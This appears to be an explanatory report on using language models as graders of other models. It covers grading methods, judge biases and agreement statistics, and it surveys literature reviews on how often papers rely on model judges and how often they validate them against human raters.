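# Language models as graders of other language models: how often papers rely on them and which claims they support

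## How one language model grades another

To compare two language models, or to check whether a new version improves on the last, someone has to grade the text they produce. In many evaluations, another language model now does the grading. It receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model is the *model judge*, and the model or agent whose output it grades is the *judged model*. The practice took shape in 2023 and has since spread quickly through the research literature.

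### Why researchers turned to models as graders

Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference reappears in the output. Both take very little computation, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that they perform poorly on open-ended text.

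A wrong answer can share more words with the reference answer than a right one does. In an invented example, a benchmark includes the question of why the Moon has phases, with the reference answer "We see a changing share of the sunlit half as the Moon orbits the Earth." One model writes answer A, "The Sun always lights one side of the Moon, and our view of that side shifts through the month." Another writes answer B, "We see a changing share of the Moon as it orbits the Earth, because the Earth's shadow covers the rest." Answer A is right, and answer B is wrong because it confuses phases with eclipses. But B contains 13 of the reference's 15 words, while A contains five, three of which are "the".

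Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard because a task such as summarising a news story has several criteria of quality and no single correct output. However, He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their graders $20 for every 20 questions, and a benchmark that relies on such votes needs new ones for each new model. Running program code against tests removes the need for human graders, but someone has to write the tests.

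### One grading call

He and colleagues describe grading as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In practice, a short script handles most of the steps surrounding the model call.

The script first sends the question to the judged model and stores the candidate answer. It then pastes the question and answer into a fixed template. In their single-answer template, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to be impartial and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They ask for a short explanation first, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. An evaluator can also add a reference answer (one known or assumed to be correct) and a rubric (a written list of criteria for awarding points) to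 the template.

The script searches the judge's reply for the bracketed number. If the number is missing, the call produces no score. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, broke the required format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases depending on the prompt, though Gao and colleagues consider the problem essentially gone in stronger models. Some evaluators don't use a written reply. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, averages the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a score of 4.4.

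The last step is to average the judge's ratings. MT-Bench, the question set in the 2023 study, has 80 questions of two turns each, so a model's overall score is the mean of 160 ratings. GPT-4 scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. With pass/fail verdicts, the overall score is the share of answers passed, and with comparisons it is a win rate. If a judge is too generous on some questions and too harsh on others, the errors largely cancel over 160 ratings, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias that runs in the same direction every time.

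### The forms of judging

The Moon question can go to a judge in four ways.

*Scoring one answer.* The judge sees only the question and answer B, and gives a score of, say, 4 out of 10. It can rely only on its own knowledge, so a judge that makes the same mistake about the Earth's shadow might give 9. The method needs relatively few calls because their number grows in proportion to the number of models. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers and that scores are likely to change with a different judge.

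In pairwise comparison, the judge sees answers A and B together and names the better one or declares a tie. Small differences are easier to see side by side. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. To reduce the effect of order, a common method is to call the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times and a tie otherwise.

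When the judge compares an answer with a reference, it sees the question, answer B and the reference, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It needs less knowledge of astronomy, but it still has to decide whether the remark about the Earth's shadow, which the reference neither mentions nor contradicts, makes the answer wrong.

In rubric scoring, the judge receives a list of criteria. Here, an answer gets one point for stating that the Sun lights one side of the Moon, one for stating that our view of the lit part changes, and one for not bringing in the Earth's shadow. Answer A earns three points and answer B earns one. Anyone can check which criteria earned points, but the quality of the grade depends heavily on who wrote the list, because a true and relevant remark earns nothing if the list omits it.

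Evaluators combine these forms. They can provide a reference with a single answer or a pair of answers, and they can include both a rubric and a reference in the same prompt.

### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a strong model could stand in for human raters. They wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. They then collected answers from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 and other judges compared the same answers. A second test used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and pick the reply they prefer.

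Later work most often quotes the finding that GPT-4 and people agreed over 80% of the time. In the first turn of MT-Bench, agreement was 85% between GPT-4 and people and 81% between people. These two figures exclude votes in which either side declared a tie, and random voting would have produced 50% agreement. When ties were counted, and GPT-4's verdicts were treated as ties if they contradicted each other after the answers were swapped, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Random voting would have produced 33% agreement under those rules.

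The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. It ran from about 70% for pairs of similar quality to nearly 100% for pairs of very different quality, so the same judge would have had a lower overall rate on a benchmark with many close pairs. GPT-4 did not necessarily grade better than a person, even though it agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. This point appears in the study's appendix, which also gives a fairer ceiling of 90%, the rate at which a single person agreed with the majority vote when ties were left out.

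The same paper named three biases that later research has continued to measure. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, usually first. *Verbosity bias* is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. *Self-enhancement bias*, also called self-preference, is a tendency for a judge to favour its own answers. Some judges rated their own answers more favourably than humans did, but they also favoured certain other models, and the paper concluded that its data could not determine whether self-enhancement bias existed.

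The fourth fault was in grading mathematics. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. GPT-4 answered correctly when it solved the problem alone, but when it judged a candidate answer of $295, it listed the correct partial sums and then added them up to $295. Over ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem itself before grading cut this to 6, and supplying a solution it had produced in a separate call cut it to 3. The sample is small, but it shows that a candidate answer can mislead the judge on a problem it can solve alone.

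### Agreement, kappa and correlation

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two graders return the same verdict. It is easy to grasp, and it flatters graders whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 90% of a set of answers and agree on 85% of them. With 200 answers the counts must be these:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
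|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two graders who passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree on 82% without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

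kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Kappa is low here because, as the table shows, the judge passed 15 of the 20 answers that the person failed. If the person's verdicts are right, the judge's *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, is 75%.

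The same 85% agreement gives a much higher kappa when chance agreement is lower. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and agree on 17. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only about 52% and kappa is 0.69.

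When nearly all labels are the same, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts who checked annotations agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because almost everything they checked was correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports alternatives, including PABAK, a variant that sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how the labels are distributed. But PABAK can be high even for a judge that never rejects an answer. If a judge passes every answer in a set where the person passes 90%, agreement is 90% and PABAK is 0.80. Kappa is exactly 0, which describes this judge more accurately. With skewed labels, it is safer to report the errors on correct and wrong answers separately than to combine them in one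 number.

Readers also need to check that agreement and kappa are calculated on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran MT-Bench with 21 newer judges and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they set at about one third for three possible verdicts. But at that chance level, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, would have a kappa of about 0.77 given its 84.9% agreement. Its reported kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement of roughly 67%, very near the 2023 figure with ties counted. The percentages probably leave ties out while the kappas include them, in which case much of the gap comes from ties.

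When grades are numbers, researchers often report *correlation* instead. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together (Pearson's version) or put the items in the same order (Spearman's). Correlation ignores a constant offset, so if a person gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 although the two never agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) adds kappa to correlation to catch judges that are consistently harsh or lenient. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, also reports the average size of the difference between the judge's grades and the human ones. It calculates kappa at the pass mark, because a judge can track human grades closely and still put answers on the wrong side of it.

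Which statistic matters depends on what the grader is used for. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared various graders on nine models' answers to trivia questions. Some graders that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave models overall scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. A plain text search for the reference answer agreed with people much less on single answers, but ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. It made similar mistakes with all nine, which barely affects their ranking even though it distorts their scores a lot.

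All these statistics also depend on which people supply the human grades. Narayanan took 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated, and compared the same judge with both panels. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not guessing. They had apparently rated something different from what the experts rated, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. A claim that a judge agrees with humans is therefore incomplete without a description of who the humans were and what they were grading.

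### Construct validity

A grade can match the right people's grades and still be poor evidence for a conclusion drawn from it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a chain that starts from a phenomenon, turns it into a task, scores the task with a metric, and uses the score to support a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right number, and the claim is whatever researchers conclude from the score about a model's reasoning.

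The model judge belongs to the third link, the metric, where Bean and colleagues list it alongside exact matching and human ratings. GSM8K's metric raises few doubts because it only checks whether a model gave the right number. Most of the argument over GSM8K therefore concerns the other links: whether models had seen the questions in training, or whether success on school problems is evidence of logical reasoning in general. A better judge would not help answer either question. A model judge also opens another gap in the middle of the chain, because its verdicts need evidence to support them.

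That evidence also has to concern the same phenomenon the grader is meant to measure. The people in the MT-Bench study said which answer they preferred, so their votes support using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference, but give much less support for using it to check correctness. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness.

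The 2023 study contains an early case of a model's judged score rising without a similar gain in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Their explanation was that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. The jump in the judged score is relevant evidence for a claim about how pleasant the model is to talk to, but it would have been misleading as evidence that the model had come to know much more.

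## How often papers use model judges, and how often they use nothing else

If Zheng and colleagues had published only the judge's scores for LLaMA, readers could not have known how little LLaMA's knowledge had grown. Several large literature reviews give an idea of how often papers report only a judge's scores, but their figures seem to conflict. The share of papers that use a model judge ranges from 17% to 46%, and the share in which the judge works "alone" ranges from 3% to 39%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which papers the reviewers counted and what total they divided by.

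### Benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues' count relied more on human readers than the others did, and it ends earliest. They started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and accepted 445.

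A reviewer recorded each paper's primary metric and could tick several options. Reviewers ticked model judges for 17.1% of the papers (about 76) and ticked nothing else for 3.1% (about 14). They ticked exact matching for 81.3% and it alone for 40.7%, and human ratings for 13.0% and those alone for 1.8%.

Fourteen papers is a small number, and the coding behind it is not very reliable. When two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, the metrics they ticked overlapped by only 55% on average. One extra tick moves a paper out of the "nothing else" group, so the 3.1% is less reliable than the 17.1%. The form asked for the primary metric, so a paper that mainly used exact matching and added a judge for a side analysis may not count as using a judge, while a paper that mainly used a judge and added ROUGE may count as using only a judge. The automatic screening probably introduced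 less error, since GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine papers that belonged in the review in a check on 50 papers.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) extends the count to August 2026. It covers 14,767 papers on the preprint server arXiv that introduce or substantially update a benchmark for language models or agents, including papers that no conference has accepted. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, read each paper in full and labelled how the benchmark scores its items. To match the partial data for 2026, Wang compares the first eight months of each year. Model judges did at least some of the scoring in 25.8% of the papers in 2024, 35.5% in 2025 and 40.3% in 2026.

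Between 2024 and 2026, the share of papers that scored against reference answers or with automatic metrics fell from 72.6% to 59.6%. The share that scored by running code, or by checking what an agent had changed in its environment, rose from 16.9% to 28.4%. The share that used human scorers fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Most benchmarks therefore still have a fixed standard to score against, but model judges have become the second most common of the four methods, and human scoring is the least common.

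The growth of benchmarks for agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions, explains very little of the rise in judge use. These benchmarks grew from 9% to 28% of the papers over the same two years, which would raise the average if they needed judges more than others did. But judge use rose within both groups, from 26.3% to 44.0% among agent benchmarks and from 25.7% to 38.8% among the rest. Of the overall rise of 14.5 percentage points, Wang attributes 0.6 to the change in share and the remainder to growth within the two groups. Judge use also rose in twelve of the thirteen subject areas and fell slightly in engineering.

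Wang checked whether a random sample of 100 papers belonged in the collection, and 99 did. Nobody did a similar check on the scoring labels. If GLM-5.3-Flash mislabelled up to 5% of the papers in each year, the errors could account for at most ten points of the 14.5-point rise, so there would still be a rise, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Papers on text generation

Unlike benchmark papers, which build tests for others to use, most papers on text generation propose a method or a model, such as a better summariser, and have to show that it works. Two reviews published in 2026 count how often these papers use model judges.

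Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, started with 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight models processed the full text of each paper and labelled whether it involved text generation and whether it used automatic metrics, a model judge or human evaluation. A majority vote decided each label, and a fourth model checked the result against the paper. The researchers then kept only papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended prose as output, which left 3,334.

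The share of these papers that used a model judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so judges are now more common. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics throughout the period, so papers mostly use judges alongside metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE rather than in place of them.

Eleven researchers annotated 110 of the papers by hand to test the extraction. The models had found every paper that used a judge, but about one in six of their positive answers was wrong. If that rate also applied to the papers from 2025, the true share would be closer to 39% than 46%. Some of the errors come from the definition, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a model judge and a trained automatic metric isn't always clear. The models agreed with the annotators on this question for 95% of the papers, so the 5% error allowance in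 Wang's calculation looks reasonable, although Wang used a different model on different papers.

The other review, *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026), goes back to 1952. It covers 24,291 papers on text generation from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. The researchers first used a small language model to extract the details of each evaluation, but it missed too many, so they searched for keywords instead. They counted a paper as using a judge if a model's name comes before a verb of evaluation, as in "GPT-4 evaluates" or "Claude rates". The search found 19 such papers from 2023, 109 from 2024 and 224 from 2025.

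The review doesn't give these counts as shares of each year's papers, but its other figures allow an estimate for 2025. Slightly more than 650 papers that year had human evaluation, and the share with human evaluation has stayed between 34% and 42% every year since 2018. That implies the corpus has roughly 1,550 to 1,900 papers from 2025, so 224 papers are about 12% to 14% of the year's total.

### Why the totals differ

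Two reviews that cover many of the same conferences thus put judge use in 2025 at 46% and at about 13%.

Part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks. Machine translation makes up more than half of the corpus that Schmidtová and colleagues searched and a quarter of Yang's. Translation researchers have well-tested automatic metrics and adopted judges late. Over the whole period, the keyword search found judges in 0.5% of translation papers and in 9.0% of papers on story generation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no translation paper used a judge in 2025. For Yang's overall figure to be 46%, about 61% of the other papers must have used one, and a corpus that was half translation would then show about 31%. Even this assumption explains less than half of the gap.

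Keyword search probably accounts for much of the rest. A pattern that looks for a model name followed by a verb would miss "we scored the summaries with GPT-4", where the verb comes first, and "we use an LLM-as-a-judge", which contains no model name. Schmidtová and colleagues call their counts a conservative lower bound. On 51 papers that people had annotated, their method found 82.4% of what it should have found, but this figure describes the keyword method as a whole, after some adjustment of the patterns. If the search had found 82% of the papers with judges, correcting for the misses would only raise the share from 13% to 16%. The patterns for judges probably miss far more than 18% of those papers.

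Broader keywords produce the opposite error. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of multilingual research, describes a search of the ACL Anthology for terms meaning "language model" paired with terms such as "judge" or "evaluator". The search returned 650 hits, but some of the papers the reviewers examined mentioned both ideas without using a language model to evaluate anything. Reading the full text, as Yang's three models did, avoids many errors of both kinds but produces the false positives described above.

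The share of papers that use model judges depends on which years are counted. In Yang's data, nearly half of recent papers used a judge, but the share across all years is only 20% (679 of 3,334) because the total includes three years in which hardly anyone used one. The 0.5% for translation is lower still because it covers decades of papers, most of them written before such judges existed. Bean's 17.1% also pools several years, although most of the papers in that review are recent.

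Yang's 46% doesn't apply to research on language models in general. Yang and colleagues excluded code generation, mathematical reasoning and instruction following because success in those tasks doesn't depend on the quality of the prose. Many of the strongest claims about reasoning come from papers on those tasks. The two benchmark reviews include them, so Wang's 40% is the better guide to how often a new test of capability involves a model judge.

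### Two meanings of "alone"

Whether a paper counts as using a model judge alone depends on the definition. One definition is *sole reliance*, which means scoring by a model judge with no other kind of measure. Another is the use of a model judge without human evaluation. A paper that presents a new summariser and reports ROUGE scores and GPT-4 ratings, but has no person read the summaries, meets only the second definition. A paper that reports only GPT-4's ratings meets both.

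The literature often blurs the difference between using a judge without human evaluation and using a judge with no other evaluation at all. Schmidtová and colleagues report that 5.5% of papers in 2025 used a judge without human evaluation. They call these papers "LLM-judge-only", but papers in that group can still report BLEU or ROUGE. The table below separates the definitions and gives each figure both as a share of all papers and as a share of the papers that use a judge.

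| Review | What "alone" means | Share of all papers | Share of judge-using papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, benchmarks, 2018–2024 | No other primary metric | 3.1% | 18% |
| Wang, benchmarks, 2022–August 2026 | No other scoring method | At least 8.5% | 38% of those with model-generated material |
| Yang and colleagues, text generation, 2020–2025 | No human evaluation | 7% | 36% |
| Schmidtová and colleagues, text generation | No human evaluation | 5.5% in 2025 | 38.6% |

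The third column shows that few papers use a judge alone, partly because most papers in every corpus don't use a judge at all. Among the 76 benchmark papers in Bean's review that did use one, 14 (18%) used nothing else. The equivalent share was much higher for exact matching, at half, and slightly lower for human ratings, at about one in seven.

In Wang's data, newer benchmarks appear more likely to rely on model judges alone. In 3,272 of the papers, a language model helped produce the test material and a model judge did some of the scoring. Of these, 2,020 also used another scoring method, while the other 1,252 (38%) had no other method among their labels. Those 1,252 are 8.5% of all the papers, but the full share relying only on model judges must be higher, because this count leaves out benchmarks that have a judge but no model-generated material.

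The 38% and Bean's 18% are only roughly comparable, so they can't establish that sole reliance has risen since 2024, though a rise is plausible. Researchers who let a model write their questions may also be more willing to let one do all the grading, so the 38% may not hold for other benchmarks that use judges. Wang also warns that a missing label doesn't prove that a method was absent. Bean's reviewers covered only peer-reviewed papers and recorded only their primary metrics.

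Few text generation papers can rely on a model judge alone, because about 95% of Yang's papers use an automatic metric. Papers with a judge and no other measure could therefore make up at most about 5% of the total, and at most a quarter of the papers that use judges.

Human evaluation is missing much more often. Of the 679 papers in Yang's review that used a judge, 433 also had human evaluation and 246 (36%) did not. Schmidtová and colleagues put the share without human evaluation at 38.6%. These two figures are close, even though the reviews' estimates of how many papers use judges differ by more than a factor of three.

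A keyword search that misses some papers with judges can still give about the right share without human evaluation, as long as it misses papers with and without human evaluation at about the same rate. This makes the agreement between the two reviews less surprising. The reviews also draw on many of the same papers, so their agreement mainly checks the detection methods and adds little as a second sample. Still, it suggests that somewhat more than a third of papers with judges have no human evaluation. The true share may be a little higher than Yang's 36%, because in the test on 110 papers the models never missed a human evaluation but sometimes reported one where there was none. Many of those mistakes, however, were in papers that the later filter on tasks removed.

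The share of all papers that used a judge without human evaluation varies more. If the 36% also held for 2025 alone, about 17% of Yang's papers from that year did so, three times the 5.5% that Schmidtová and colleagues report. The 5.5% omits papers whose judges the keyword search missed.

None of these papers in the keyword review appeared in a journal, where Schmidtová and colleagues think researchers have been slower to adopt the practice. About half of those from 2025 used OpenAI models available only through the company's servers. When a company withdraws such a model, nobody can run the same judge again, or use human grades instead if none were collected.

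### A second metric need not check the judge

Although 61.7% of papers also use another scoring method, that method often can't check the model judge's scores, because the two methods grade different things.

Suppose a benchmark contains 500 multiple-choice questions graded by exact matching and 100 essay questions graded by a judge. A reviewer filling in Bean's form would tick two metrics, so the paper wouldn't count as relying on a judge alone. But the judge is the only grader of the essays, and the exact matches don't show whether it grades them well. Such mixtures are probably common, since 46.4% of the benchmarks in Bean's review asked for free responses and fewer than half of those asked for nothing else. Wang similarly points out that labels attached to a whole paper don't show which part of the benchmark each one describes.

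A model judge and an automatic metric may measure different qualities even when they grade the same outputs. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 50 papers for statements of what each automatic metric was supposed to measure. The annotators agreed that a paper had named a quality for only 21% of the 183 metrics they found. The quality named for BLEU was coherence in one case, retained content in another and relevance in a third. A high ROUGE score is weak support for a judge's rating of a summary's factual accuracy. On the question about the Moon's phases, an overlap metric and a judge that confused phases with eclipses would both favour the wrong answer, so their agreement would not be evidence that it was right.

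A disagreement between the metrics is more informative, but someone has to read the outputs to find out which metric is wrong. If a new summariser gains on the judge's rating and loses on ROUGE, it may be paraphrasing well, or it may have picked up a style that the judge overrates.

A second measure can still limit what a paper may claim without checking the judge at all, as MMLU did for LLaMA.

A paper that includes human evaluation can still rely on a model judge alone for some of its claims. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers on long-form generation (free-form text, excluding translation and code), all of which had human evaluation. About half also used a model judge, and 20% of those, or roughly one in ten of the 284, used it on qualities that no person had rated. In such a paper, people might rate fluency while only the judge rates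 factual accuracy. A count by paper would record both kinds of evaluation, even though any claim about accuracy rests on the judge.

The sample contains only papers with human evaluation, so it can't measure how many papers rely solely on model judges, or what share of judges are used without human evaluation. "About half" also isn't an estimate of how many long-form papers use judges in general. The sample does show that the 36% and 38.6% in the table understate how often at least one result depends on a judge without human evaluation alongside it. Even when people evaluate the same quality as the judge, this only makes it possible to check the judge, and in Yang's data just 37% of the papers with judges reported a direct comparison.

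### Whether judges displace human evaluation

In Yang's figures, the share of papers using model judges rose from almost nothing in 2020 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell by eight percentage points. One simple explanation is that researchers replaced human evaluators with models.

Papers that use model judges report human evaluation more often than papers that don't. From the totals in Yang's review, 64% of the papers with a judge also had human evaluation, compared with 48% of the papers without one. In a regression that adjusts for the year, the conference and the four largest tasks, papers with a judge were 28% more likely to report human evaluation (ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Yang and colleagues conclude that the growing use of judges does not mean that they are replacing human evaluation.

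That conclusion goes further than the ratio supports. Suppose a conference publishes 100 papers a year, of which 60 produce open-ended text and 40 produce short answers that exact matching can grade. Before model judges exist, all 60 open-ended papers use human evaluation. Later, 50 of those 60 adopt a judge, and 18 of the 50 drop human evaluation to save money. Human evaluation falls from 60% to 42% of papers entirely because judges replaced it. Yet 32 of the 50 papers with a judge still use human evaluation, compared with 10 of the 50 without one, so papers with a judge are 3.2 times as likely to include it.

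In this example, the ratio is high because the papers that need a model judge are also the ones that need human evaluation. Controlling for the task removes some of this effect, but even within a task such as question answering, answers range from one word to long explanations. The ratio does rule out the possibility that adopting a judge nearly always means giving up human evaluation.

Less reassuringly, the same review found that, with judge use and the other factors held constant, papers from 2025 were still 14% less likely to have human evaluation than those from 2020, although the confidence interval (0.74 to 1.00) only just excludes no change. In the trends for single tasks, human evaluation also dipped in dialogue and summarisation after 2023 and dropped steeply in question answering while judge use grew. Yang and colleagues call this a potential substitution effect.

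Schmidtová and colleagues find no decline in human evaluation. The share of papers using it varied between 34% and 42% after 2018, and a regression over the years 2015 to 2025 shows no trend (coefficient 0.0023, p = 0.69). But the regression could hardly have detected model judges replacing human evaluation on the scale possible so far. By their count, 5.5% of papers in 2025 used a judge without human evaluation. Even if every one of these had dropped human evaluation because a judge was available, the overall share would have fallen by 5.5 points, which is less than the 8-point range in which it already varies. Judges were also rare until the last two of the eleven years. The corpus excludes workshop papers after 2022, and human evaluation is less common in workshops, so the recent shares may be slightly too high.

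Long-form generation is where one would most expect judges to replace people, because reading long texts is slow and automatic metrics work poorly on them. Mei and colleagues sorted 9,172 papers from five conference series with keywords and the majority vote of three language models. Adding up their counts for each year gives the following:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,314 | 2,810 | 4,048 |
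| Papers on long-form generation | 731 | 871 | 2,018 |
| Of these, with human evaluation | 446 | 573 | 872 |
| Share of long-form papers | 61% | 66% | 43% |
| Share of all papers | 19% | 20% | 22% |

The fall from 66% to 43% in one year is the strongest sign of decline in any of these reviews, and sorting errors are unlikely to explain it. A check of 50 long-form papers that the models had classed as lacking human evaluation found that three had it. Errors in the other direction were more common, since 72 of the 356 papers that the researchers picked for hand-coding failed at least one of the two criteria. Either kind of error could produce the fall only if its rate had changed sharply between 2024 and 2025.

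But the number of papers with human evaluation rose by half in that year. The share fell because the number of long-form papers more than doubled. Perhaps the additional papers would have used human graders in earlier years but used a model judge instead. Or they may come from kinds of research that never relied on human graders and only recently began to produce long outputs. To tell which, we would need to know how the 1,146 long-form papers without human evaluation in 2025 graded their outputs. Mei and colleagues recorded judge use only in papers that had human evaluation, so their data cannot link the decline to judges.

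Wang's benchmark data follow the same pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of benchmarks that people score halved, but the number of these benchmarks rose from about 165 to about 270 because the field grew so fast. The number that use a model judge rose from 433 to 2,309 in the same period.

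## How often the judge is checked against people, and what the check shows

Yang and colleagues examined the 433 text-generation papers that had both a judge and human evaluation to see how many checked the judge by comparing its grades with the human ones. A language model read each paper and recorded whether the authors had made this comparison, which statistic they had used and what they had found. It identified 254 papers with an explicit comparison.

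### One count, three percentages

Those 254 papers are 58.7% of the papers with both kinds of grades, 37.4% of the 679 papers with a judge, and 7.6% of all 3,334 papers in the review. Yang and colleagues give the last figure in their abstract as "fewer than 8% of papers". It is a poor guide to how careful researchers are, because only 679 papers had a judge to check, so the figure could not have been higher than about 20%.

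The 58.7% errs in the other direction because it leaves out the 246 papers that used a judge without any human evaluation, which have the least evidence that the judge works. The 37.4% is the better estimate of how likely it is that the authors checked the judge behind a given score.

Comparisons between judges and people have become more common only because more papers use judges. The share of those papers that make the comparison doesn't seem to be rising. In 2025, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% compared it with people, or about 35% of the papers with a judge.

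The language model that looked for comparisons between judges and people agreed with human annotators on 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers. At that error rate, it would have misclassified about 48 of the 433 papers. If all 48 errors were in the same direction, the true share of papers using a judge that checked it against people could be as low as 30% or as high as 44%, still less than half.

Many of the missing comparisons would have taken little extra work. Of the 179 papers that had both kinds of grades but didn't compare them, 76.3% (about 137) had people and the judge rate at least one of the same qualities. If both had graded the same outputs, the researchers only needed to calculate a correlation. Some may not have thought of it, and others may have calculated it and left out a disappointing result, but we can't tell which from the published papers.

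Yang and colleagues counted any explicit comparison between a judge and people, so a correlation over 20 outputs counts as much as one over 2,000. The rate is much higher if any human evaluation in the paper counts. Schmidtová and colleagues' keyword search found some in 61% of the papers with a judge, and the figure in Yang's data is 64%. These papers did not necessarily compare the judge with the human evaluation. In Yang's data, assuming they did would overstate the share of checked judges by 26 percentage points.

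### Healthcare and multilingual research

Careful checking matters in healthcare because a judge that passes a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis could contribute to harm. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used a model judge. Thirteen had no human evaluators. The other 36 had a median of three evaluators, and 21 of those studies had four or fewer. Only five had 20 or more, including HealthBench, a test of how models handle health conversations, which involved 262 physicians.

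The 36 studies used experts in three ways. In some, experts wrote or annotated reference material, and the researchers compared the judge's scores with it. In others, experts scored the same outputs as the judge. In the rest, experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards, with no item-by-item comparison. This last method is the weakest, because a reviewer who has already seen the judge's verdict may go along with it. So at most 73% of these studies, and probably fewer, properly compared the judge with people.

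The review also counted tests for bias, such as whether the judge favours longer answers or the one it sees first. The split happens to be the same, with 36 studies reporting no such test and 13 reporting one. Three studies tested for the effect of answer order and one for length. A small human panel is unlikely to make up for the missing tests. If three doctors grade 50 answers, the judge may agree with them on most and still consistently inflate the scores of longer answers slightly.

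Some research on languages other than English uses a language model as a judge without reporting how its grades compare with human grades or other trusted labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the review of multilingual papers, narrowed its 650 search hits to 49 by also requiring a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", meaning a language with little data for training models. Of those 49 papers, 33 used a language model to evaluate outputs. Twenty-three of the 33 made that comparison in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight reported no check.

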